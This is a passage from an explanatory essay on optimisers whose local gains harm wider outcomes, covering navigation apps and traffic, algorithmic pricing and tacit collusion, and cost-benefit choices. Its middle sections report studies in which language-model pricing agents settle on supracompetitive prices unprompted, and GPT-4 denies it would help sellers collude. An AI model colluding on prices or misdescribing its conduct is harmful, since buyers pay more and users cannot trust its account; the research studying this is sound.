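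Between 2013 and 2017, evening traffic leaving the freeway grew by half at one exit and tripled at another. Google Maps often recommended both exits. Trips on the four alternative routes took about 20%, or around five minutes, longer in 2015 than in 2014. Freeway drivers gained very little, since their trip still took about 15 minutes. Cabannes suggests that new drivers may have filled the space on the freeway, or that too few cars left it to make a difference.

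These figures don't prove that the apps were responsible. Detectors at the exits count cars but don't show where they are going, and some of the extra traffic came from growth in the area. Cabannes thinks growth alone is unlikely to have tripled the traffic at one exit, which seems reasonable. Measuring the apps' share would require data on the paths of individual cars, and he notes that those data were not available.

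Still, the apps probably do affect particular streets, since anyone can look up the routes they recommend. In Fremont, California, Google Maps suggested side roads that were up to ten minutes faster than the freeway at rush hour. Residents in many places have complained of noise, danger and delay. Leonia, New Jersey, restricted access for non-residents, and Fremont added stop signs and speed bumps.

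Like a toll, a speed bump makes the shortcut less attractive to drivers and to the app. However, it slows drivers down instead of charging them, so it raises no revenue, and residents have to drive over it too.

Rerouted traffic can seriously harm a street even when drivers as a whole save time. A few hundred extra cars an hour make little difference on a freeway but can transform a residential road. A study of one neighbourhood therefore can't show whether the city as a whole is worse off, and a citywide average can hide the harm to that neighbourhood.

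### Results for whole cities

Arora, Li and colleagues at Google (2021) made an early estimate in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* by simulating traffic in Salt Lake City on a December day in 2020. They first ran the simulation with the routes people had taken, according to their phones' location histories. Then they randomly chose as many drivers as had asked Google Maps for directions and gave them the fastest route based on recent traffic in the simulation. Those drivers saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions.

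Among drivers whose route changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The second figure is probably the source of the 3.4% that Luccioni and colleagues quote for Google's AI navigation, and it excludes drivers who were already taking the route the app would have suggested.

The study measured the benefit to app users but did not report the effect on other drivers. Those drivers kept the same routes in both runs, but their trips could still have become faster or slower because the app users changed theirs. The simulation also used light pandemic traffic. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings in heavier traffic, but drivers also delay one another most in those conditions. Google has since run a field experiment in ten cities, so the simulation is now mainly of historical interest.

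#### Three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) came much closer to measuring the total effect in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using trips from GPS records and recommended routes from six services run by Bing, Google, Mapbox and TomTom. For each service, they raised the adoption rate from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated each step ten times with different drivers using the app.

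Route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car uses, rose very slightly at low adoption rates and then fell. At full adoption it was 12 to 14% lower than without the app in Florence, 10 to 14% lower in Rome and 4 to 7% lower in Milan.

Using fewer roads doesn't necessarily cause more pollution. Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated an imaginary city with a grid of streets. When all the cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. The savings levelled off only when the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first. In the real cities, too, most services reduced emissions when traffic was light.

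In heavy traffic, the results varied widely. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22% at full adoption. In Florence, the cuts were largest at 70 to 80% adoption and shrank above that. In Rome, all six services cut emissions at low adoption, but at high adoption four raised them above the level with no app use: TomTom Fastest by 0.52%, Google Maps by 2.22%, Mapbox by 4.61% and Bing Maps by 9.10%.

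The two cities probably differed because the services sent drivers in Rome to a few major roads that were already crowded, whereas in Milan they sent them to major roads with room to spare.

TomTom's eco-routing service balances travel time against fuel use, but it followed the same pattern as the others. In Rome its savings peaked at 70% adoption and then declined, although it was not one of the four services that ended up above the no-app level. Giving each driver a greener target therefore does not solve the problem.

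Rome is therefore a plausible case of divergence at high adoption, and Milan is a plausible case of an app that helps almost everyone. In both cities, it is an assumption that the app users saved time, because Cornacchia and colleagues concentrated on emissions and route diversity. The recommended routes also reflected typical traffic for that hour, so the simulated apps could not react to the jams they created.

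A real app would detect a jam and send later drivers elsewhere, which might spread the traffic out again. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect constant feedback between drivers and apps to make the concentration worse. Neither view is obviously right. When Cabannes simulated apps with live information around Interstate 210, the apps' predictions became less accurate once about 30% of drivers used them, because many drivers took the same detour before the apps had registered its effect.

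Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, found a more extreme version in a model with two routes of limited capacity. If most drivers have the app and nearly all follow it, more cars may head for the faster route than can get onto it. A queue then builds up at the start, even though the two routes together have room for everyone. The modelled app compares travel times on the routes but ignores the wait to enter them, so it keeps recommending the faster route despite the queue. An app that counted the wait might avoid some of the queueing.

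#### What changes over time

People also learn from experience, which most simulations leave out. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) had laboratory participants choose between routes repeatedly and gave congestion information to none, some or all of them. Informing everyone made the group less efficient at first. After people had adjusted, groups with some or all participants informed did better than groups with none informed.

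An evaluator who stopped that experiment early would have misjudged its long-run effect. The result probably applies best to commuters, who face the same choice every morning with many of the same people, and less well to visitors who drive through a city once and have no chance to adjust.

The number of trips can change as well, though Cabannes and the Google and Italian simulations hold it fixed. If an app makes driving faster, more people may decide to drive, which is another case of rebound. If roads get slower, some people will give up the trip or take the train. Levinson (2026) connects this effect with Braess's paradox in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*. Models with a fixed number of trips may therefore overstate the extra delay at high adoption, but they also leave out the loss to people who stopped driving because of the delay.

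### The drivers without an app

In the Californian study, drivers near Los Angeles seem to have left the freeway for smaller streets, whereas in the Italian simulations they moved towards highways and main roads. These roads make up only about 6% of the network, but going from no adoption to full adoption raised their share of emissions from 18 to 36% in Florence, from 10 to 26% in Milan and from 26 to 34% in Rome.

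The disagreement may reflect real differences between the cities, but the modellers' assumptions about drivers without an app could also produce it on their own. Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, assumed that these drivers know little about low-capacity roads. Such drivers use the main roads, so an app that shows them more routes will tend to move traffic onto side streets.

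Cornacchia and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption. For each driver without an app, their simulator multiplied the expected time on every road segment by a random number between 1 and 5 and picked the route with the lowest total. The errors partly cancel out over a long trip, but they differ from driver to driver. Drivers without an app are therefore spread over many streets, and almost any shared source of advice would concentrate them on fewer.

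Part of the fall in route diversity is therefore built into the model. The savings in Milan also depend on the assumption, because they are measured against drivers who misjudge the roads at random. If real drivers in Milan know the city better than that, the app saves them less.

Cornacchia and colleagues checked whether the size of the errors mattered by repeating the simulations with upper limits of 3 and 7 instead of 5, and found consistent results. But the errors were still independent in those simulations, and real drivers share many of theirs. Drivers follow the same signs and have the same habits, so they can crowd onto the same roads without an app. An app might then spread the traffic out, as in the second of Cabannes's examples.

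Arora and colleagues used recorded trips, which are in principle a better starting point because nobody has to guess how people choose routes. But some of the recorded drivers were probably already following an app. To learn how people drive without one, a city would need records from before the apps became common, and its roads and traffic have changed since then.

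## Pricing algorithms that push one another's prices up

Navigation apps affect one another only through traffic, whereas pricing algorithms can respond directly to their rivals' prices. This can raise prices in two ways. Simple rules can keep marking up one another's prices until they are absurd, or learning algorithms can settle on prices that are high but look ordinary. Absurd prices are easy to notice and hardly anyone pays them, but prices that are a few per cent too high can cost buyers money for years.

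### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, each for well over a million dollars. Eisen kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern in the prices (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

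Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The more expensive copy started at $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Its price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Ten repricing cycles multiply a price by about 10.8, which is enough to produce that increase.

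Both rules made some sense. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, and so needed a markup to cover the purchase.

If one seller sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the rival sets its price at *b* times the first seller's, both prices change by a factor of *ab* in each cycle. They grow without limit if *ab* is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Whether one seller's rule is safe therefore depends on the other's. Bordeebook's 27% markup on its rival's price would have been harmless if the rival had set prices from its own costs.

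At one cycle a day, a $100 book takes about six weeks to pass $2 million, so probably nobody at either company had looked at the listing for some time. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped both prices from climbing. If profnath's price had stopped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254.

Profnath eventually cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. The sellers apparently had not corrected their pricing rules, because *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) found the book back up at $237.19 on 23 April.

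This famous case is a poor example of divergence because it was a malfunction, though one that took two programs to produce. The sellers presumably sold nothing at those prices, and a buyer could still get a used copy for $35.54.

### How high prices can last without an agreement

Economists use a model of repeated price competition to study the more serious problem. In each round, the sellers set their prices at the same time, customers decide what to buy, and everyone sees the prices before the next round. The *competitive price* is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' combined profit. A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the competitive one.

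Several of the experiments below use the same simple market or a version of it. Two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 to make, and 100 potential customers can buy either product or neither. The market's demand formula gives these results:

| Prices | Profit per round | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers charge 1.47 (competitive) | 22 each | 94 |
| Both sellers charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 34 each | 73 |
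| One seller cuts from 1.92 to 1.66 | 41 for that seller, 20 for the other | 84 |

If the sellers set prices only once, the monopoly price would not hold, because either seller could gain about 7 in profit by undercutting the other. Over many rounds, the rival can respond by cutting its own price. In each round of a price war at 1.47, each seller earns about 11 less than at the monopoly price, which is more than the first cut gained.

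Whether that threat works depends on patience. Let *M* be a seller's profit at the monopoly price, *D* its profit in the round when it undercuts, and *N* its profit in a price war. Suppose the seller values next round's profit at a fraction *δ* of this round's. If the price war would last for ever, keeping the high price pays as long as

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *M*) ÷ (*D* − *N*)

which is about 0.39 in this market. Even a fairly impatient seller would leave the high price alone.

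Economists call this *tacit collusion*, because the sellers never have to talk to each other. Everyone in the standing crowd at the stadium ended up worse off, but here both sellers gain and the buyers lose. Most of the buyers' loss is money that goes to the sellers. The rest is the benefit lost by the 21 customers who stop buying, which nobody else gains.

### Algorithms that learn to charge more

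In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple algorithms can learn to behave this way by themselves. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Two copies competing in the market above learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices back, although nobody had programmed them to retaliate.

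Critics doubted that pricing algorithms would push one another's prices up in real shops. Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, and at one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take over 1,300 years. Some later studies also found that programs can get stuck at high prices simply because they haven't explored enough to learn that undercutting pays.

#### The experiments with GPT-4

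Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy's prompt included both sellers' prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profit, and any notes it had left for itself. The prompt didn't include the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a computer. The main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit, and nothing in the prompt suggested retaliating or avoiding price wars.

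Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor will usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first version, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

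The extra sentence didn't teach the model anything, since copies given the first version consistently said yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting sells more. The sentence seems to have worked by shifting the model's focus, which makes it hard to judge a pricing agent by reading its instructions. Asking the agent is no more reliable. GPT-4 told a user that it would not help sellers collude, and a shopkeeper could reasonably have believed it.

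The first version also led the model to write more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to various early rounds and replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Deleting the notes could itself have changed the price, but prices fell by 0.038 when they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, so the reasoning does affect the price. The effect is small, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

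In the runs with higher prices, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. Retaliation that mild would not deter a rational seller. The agents may have kept prices up because they predicted a harsher response than they would have got. However, Fish and colleagues measured average behaviour, and a very large cut might have started a price war.

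They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79. The average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Two years of progress in language models had reduced the problem somewhat but not removed it.

#### How the seller sets up the model

Results also depend on the software around the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms drive prices close to cost there. Language-model agents kept prices high if they chose a new price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits, and every 25 rounds they set the odds of charging each possible price. When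 those agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

An evaluator therefore has to test the pricing system as the seller will use it. Testing the underlying model with a different memory or a different schedule for changing prices could produce the opposite result.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that regulators could not stop algorithms from pushing prices up just by banning those that punish price cuts, because prices can rise without such punishment.

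In one model, one seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which learns from past rounds and ends up doing at least as well as the best single price would have. The other seller picks each price at random, with fixed odds. It ignores its rival's prices, so it cannot threaten to respond to them.

Prices can still be high. Suppose production costs nothing, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets them all. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. In 37% of rounds, the random seller charges the maximum of 1. In the other rounds it charges between 0.37 and 1, with odds set so that its rival would earn about 0.37 per round at any price in that range.

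The learning seller then earns almost the same at any of those prices, so a slight change in the odds is enough to make a price just below 1 its best choice. At that price it gets the customers in the 37% of rounds when the random seller charges 1, and the random seller undercuts it in all the others. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round on average, so buyers pay an average of 0.74.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price whenever the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The factors they could prove are small, but they also give numerical evidence for about 74%, as in the example. If the first seller uses a stricter kind of algorithm, called *no-swap-regret*, the pair can be in equilibrium, so neither seller gains by switching algorithms.

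The computer scientist Jason Hartline draws a different conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. He would allow sellers to use only no-swap-regret algorithms, because prices become competitive when every seller uses one. He and his colleagues have devised a way to check for this property without seeing an algorithm's code. He also says the example is not collusion, because one of the sellers is doing nothing wrong.

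Hartline's rule would work in the model, but it would be hard to apply to a small seller who sets prices carelessly or by hand. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, says that being "kind of dumb" has not historically been illegal. Whether the pricing counts as collusion matters in court, but it doesn't change the 0.74 that buyers pay.

### Sellers who use the same model

The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model hurt themselves by sharing an algorithm. Sellers who share one may instead help themselves at their customers' expense. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, study two sellers who both follow the advice of one language model and can charge either a high or a low price. With one choice of numbers, the profits are:

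| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| This seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| This seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by setting a low price, whatever the rival does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. In each round the model leans towards either high or low prices, and each seller receives advice that matches this lean with a probability that Cao and Hu call the *output fidelity*. The model's provider then retrains the model on data from both sellers. If sellers with high prices earned more than those with low prices, the retrained model leans towards high prices more often.

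Suppose the model leans toward the high price half the time and the low price half the time, and fidelity is 90%. Sellers who receive high-price advice then earn 2.73 on average, and those who receive low-price advice earn 2.27. The high price looks better only because a seller who gets that advice usually has a rival who got it too. Retraining credits the seller's high price with profits that come from the rival's high price.

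High prices can sustain themselves once fidelity passes a threshold. If *r* is half the profit each seller makes when both charge the high price (1.5 in the table), the threshold is

½ × (1 + √((2 − *r*) ÷ *r*))

or about 79% here. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the result depends on where the model starts. At 90% fidelity, a model that initially leans high more than about 8% of the time ends up doing so about 92% of the time, whereas one that starts below 8% drifts down to zero.

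Cao and Hu note that sellers increase fidelity when they set a model to give consistent answers, which sounds like good practice. Infrequent retraining also makes high prices more likely once the model starts above the lower limit, because each update averages over so much data that a run of chance results is unlikely to return the model to low prices.

The mechanism is plausible, but it requires a provider to retrain its model on competing sellers' prices and some indication of their profits. Cao and Hu cite AI companies' data-sharing policies as a possible source. Such data may therefore be available, but the policies don't show that any company has used the data to improve its pricing advice. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' queries from training, so the high prices those agents set must have had another cause.

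### Evidence from real markets

#### German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, but stations didn't announce when they adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred the adoption dates from the stations' prices. They searched for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changes its price. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available.

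A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, and in a simple comparison that change would look like an effect of the software. To reduce this problem, the study used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A decision at headquarters affects hundreds of stations and is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one of them.

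In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same colleagues estimated that adoption raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did.

The result for stations without competitors makes the study much more convincing. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better or by cutting costs, those stations should have gained too. The weak point is that adoption is estimated from breaks in pricing. Some stations with a break may have changed their prices for another reason, and some adopters may have shown no break.

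A margin is also only a small part of the price of petrol. If a station makes 10 cents on each litre, a 28% increase in its margin adds less than 3 cents to the price. Drivers can easily miss that, but the extra they pay adds up across a country.

An evaluator who gave the pricing software to only one station in each two-station area would have found no effect on margins and concluded that the software was harmless.

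#### American rents

The software company RealPage recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete with one another. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected records of which property managers used such software between 2005 and 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data had managers who used it.

The software had at least one clear benefit. Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that it helped landlords respond faster to the market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents than similar buildings and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty flats. Coordination alone would not explain the lower rents, because a landlord who coordinates with others has no reason to charge less than everyone else in a recession.

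Coordination was harder to detect because in good times it produces the same pattern as quick reactions, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas quick reactions would have moved both in the same direction. The spread of a rival company's software had no significant effect.

Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same result, so the researchers added a test based on a statistical model of how renters choose homes in ten cities. The costs implied by the observed rents depend on whether landlords maximise their own profits or users of the same software maximise their combined profits. Under the correct assumption, the implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect demand but not costs. The test favoured the assumption of combined profit maximisation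 for users of the same software, but not for users of different software.

The evidence that coordination raised rents is stronger than the evidence on how much it raised them. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that it added an average of $25 a month to the rent on about 4.2 million homes in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on 4.2 million homes comes to $1.26 billion. Their slides for a conference held six days after the date on the paper give $53 a month. In December 2024, White House economists had estimated $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing*. These monthly estimates range from just under 2% to about 5% of a typical rent of $1,431.

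The test also compares only two explanations, and a third might fit better. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling landlords' data can change rents even if each landlord still competes with the others. Calder-Wang and Kim say their result is not forensic evidence of price-fixing. But tenants care about the rents themselves, and the result is good evidence that rents behaved as if users of the same software were coordinating.

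### Conditions that break up high prices

Most laboratory studies give every seller the same algorithm, information and goal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed these conditions one at a time, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
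|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effects of patience and data fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gives too little weight to the price war that would follow a cut. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when the rival has undercut it, so it can't threaten to respond.

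An agent's patience may be hard to control through instructions, however. When Fish and colleagues told both of their agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues still told the agents to seek profit over many rounds, whereas Keppo and colleagues gave their short-sighted agents a shorter horizon.

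Having more sellers is not a reliable safeguard against higher prices. Prices rose further with three agents than with two, and collapsed only with five. Part of the rise may come from how it was measured, because the competitive price usually falls when more sellers enter, which leaves more room for prices above it.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that four sellers using AI models can keep prices well above the competitive level. Each seller used a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79%, which is what they would earn if they all charged about a third more than the competitive price. Four copies of Gemini captured 72%, and four of DeepSeek captured 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, but only because they raised their prices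 past the monopoly level and drove customers away.

Mixing the models did not lower sellers' profits on average. Sellers earned more than expected from the single-model markets when the mix included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, and less when it included Claude. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Diversity can therefore help or make things worse depending on the combination, so a regulator who wanted to rely on it would have to know which models the sellers were using.

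Weaker competition between algorithms can even benefit buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose algorithms set both prices and advertising bids. When shoppers have high search costs, the algorithms can settle on lower bids, and the sellers' savings on advertising lead to lower prices. The study's data from an online marketplace fit this prediction, with lower prices where high search costs coincided with wide use of pricing algorithms.

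### What the law covers

American antitrust law usually requires an agreement between competitors, and there is none when two programs each learn to charge high prices. RealPage was an easier target because it was an intermediary between landlords and held their data. Even so, McQuade (2025) argues that existing law does not adequately address RealPage's system and that new legislation should target the system's essential features.

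The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, the terms require RealPage to stop using competitors' non-public information while its software is running, remove features that limit price decreases, and keep discussions based on such data out of its user-group meetings. These terms address the shared data and a bias towards higher rents, but landlords can keep using the software.

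California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. The law also helps lawsuits get past the first stage, because the plaintiff no longer has to rule out that the sellers acted independently.

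New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools several landlords' data. It covers fewer markets than California's law but is stricter about rents, because a landlord can break it without a separate agreement with a competitor.

Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to market data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%, which gives some support to limits on data. But they took data away from only one of the two agents, and a general ban would affect every seller.

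None of these measures clearly covers the sellers in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Those sellers used separate agents, shared no private data and gave no instruction to collude. The same is largely true of petrol stations that read one another's posted prices. A law aimed at the seller who raises prices would also not easily reach the one who benefits. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini's high prices pushed the others' prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and took more of the profit.

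## Choosing which wider outcomes to measure

When pricing software raises the margins of two neighbouring petrol stations, an evaluator who counts only the stations would call it a success, but one who also counts their customers might call it a divergence. So before looking at results, an evaluator has to decide whose outcomes to count, which quantities to measure, over what area and period, and against which baseline.

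### Five choices that can reverse the verdict

Economists call the question of whose gains and losses count *standing*. Most government agencies give analysts only permissive or vague guidance on it, according to *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022). In a teaching example from Appalachian State University, a bus line has local net benefits of $40 and a rail line $35, so the town prefers the bus. But $10 of the bus's benefit is a federal subsidy funded by taxpayers elsewhere. If those taxpayers count too, the bus's net benefit is only $30 and rail is better.

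The same choice matters in climate policy. Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022) reports that the Trump administration put the harm from climate change at about a tenth of the Obama administration's figure, mainly because it counted only impacts within the United States. A regulation whose cost per ton of emissions cut fell between the two figures would pass only under the Obama figure.

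The choice of which quantities to measure is harder to notice, because the optimiser's own target is usually the easiest to measure. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, imagine a company that gives its employees time slots at the water cooler. Waiting times fall, but people no longer meet there by chance, and the company may lose more from weaker collaboration than it gains from shorter waits. Measuring only waiting times would show an improvement even if employees got less work done.

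Whether emissions rise or fall can depend on the area measured. Ekvall (2020) notes in *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* that a Swedish power station that also heats nearby homes produces emissions of its own, but its electricity replaces electricity from other plants. If the station emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide and the electricity it replaces would have caused 130, emissions rise by 100 tons at the site but fall by 30 tons across the whole electricity system.

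A short horizon can favour an option whose harm comes late. An incinerator pollutes as soon as it burns rubbish, while a landfill can leak for decades after its managers have left. In the 1990s, Tillman, Ekvall and colleagues complained in *Choice of system boundaries in life cycle assessment* that most published comparisons ignored emissions from landfills, which makes burying rubbish look cleaner than it is. A short horizon can also make an option look worse than it is, as in the laboratory experiment where congestion information made drivers less efficient at first and more efficient later.

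Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict on an optimiser more than once. Suppose the average commute in a city is 30 minutes before a routing app arrives and 33 minutes a year later. Compared with the previous year, the city is 3 minutes worse off. If a new suburb would have pushed the average to 35 minutes anyway, the app has saved 2 minutes. If the city could have reached 32 minutes by retiming its traffic lights instead, the average commute is 1 minute longer with the app than it would have been with that alternative.

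Only the last two comparisons use a counterfactual, and they measure different things, so an evaluator should usually report both. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, recommends comparing AI models with no AI, simple rules of thumb and remedies that don't involve machine learning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly includes as a criterion whether a system outperforms both the status quo and the alternatives.

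### A worked table

Suppose an app starts sending some of its users through side streets in the morning. Each of its 4,000 users saves 3 minutes, but the city's 6,000 other drivers lose 1 minute each because cars rejoining the main road hold them up. The new routes are also longer. All the numbers in the table, including the dollar values, are invented.

| Outcome | Change per day | Value assumed | Worth per day |
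|---|---|---|---|
| App users (4,000) | 200 hours saved | $15 an hour | +$3,000 |
| All drivers (10,000, including app users) | 100 hours saved | $15 an hour | +$1,500 |
| Residents of side streets (300 households) | 250 more cars an hour at the peak | $2 per household | −$600 |
| Emissions | 2 more tons of carbon dioxide | $200 a ton | −$400 |

The sum is +$500 a day. It leaves out the first line, because the second already includes the app users' time.

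A change that saved every driver 12 seconds and harmed nobody would also be worth $500 a day, but proposing it to the people on the side streets would be very different. The single figure also does not show the 100 hours that drivers without the app lose. A table with a line for each party avoids this, and the University of Queensland's *Standing and Perspective in CBA* calls this disaggregated analysis.

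The total also depends on the $2 a day assigned to each household for noise and danger, which is very hard to measure. At $4, the total is −$100 and the routing change becomes a divergence. The sign changes at about $3.67. An evaluator can report that figure along with the total, so that readers can judge whether a household on a suddenly busy street loses more than that each day.

Some analysts also give extra weight to the gains and losses of certain people, such as poorer people. An exercise in the notes from Appalachian State University gives half of the people a weight of 1.2. Giving the residents the same weight would leave the sum at +$380, and the sum would become negative only if their weight were above about 1.83.

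Despite its faults, a sum is still necessary when some lines improve, others get worse, and somebody has to decide. The city must either allow the new routes or block them, and a list of gains and losses doesn't settle which. *Position* suggests plotting *Pareto frontiers*, which contain only the options for which no alternative does better on one line without doing worse on another. This eliminates plainly bad options, but anyone choosing among the rest is still trading residents' peace against drivers' time, whether or not they write down the rate.

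One alternative to weighting an outcome is to set a limit on it. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) distinguishes an objective, which an optimiser tries to maximise, from a constraint, which only rules options out. The city could require that no side street carry more than 200 cars an hour and let the app save as much time as it can within that rule. This protects residents without requiring the city to weigh their quiet against the time saved. But a constraint doesn't rank the options it permits, so the app would treat a street with 199 cars an hour as no worse than one with 20.

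### What happens to outcomes the objective leaves out

An evaluator who leaves an outcome out of the table only fails to see it, but an optimiser whose objective leaves it out may sacrifice it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens.

Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each also has a minimum value. Someone then gives an optimiser a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes.

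Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the optimiser has finished, but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering that attribute a little would free some resources and would not reduce the objective.
3. Spending those resources on an attribute in the objective would raise the objective.
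4. The optimiser could therefore still improve, so it had not finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommender as their example. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The recommender's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with a minimum of zero for each attribute.

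| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total rises with the objective to its maximum of 20, then falls while the objective keeps improving. An evaluator who checked early would have found the recommender good for everyone.

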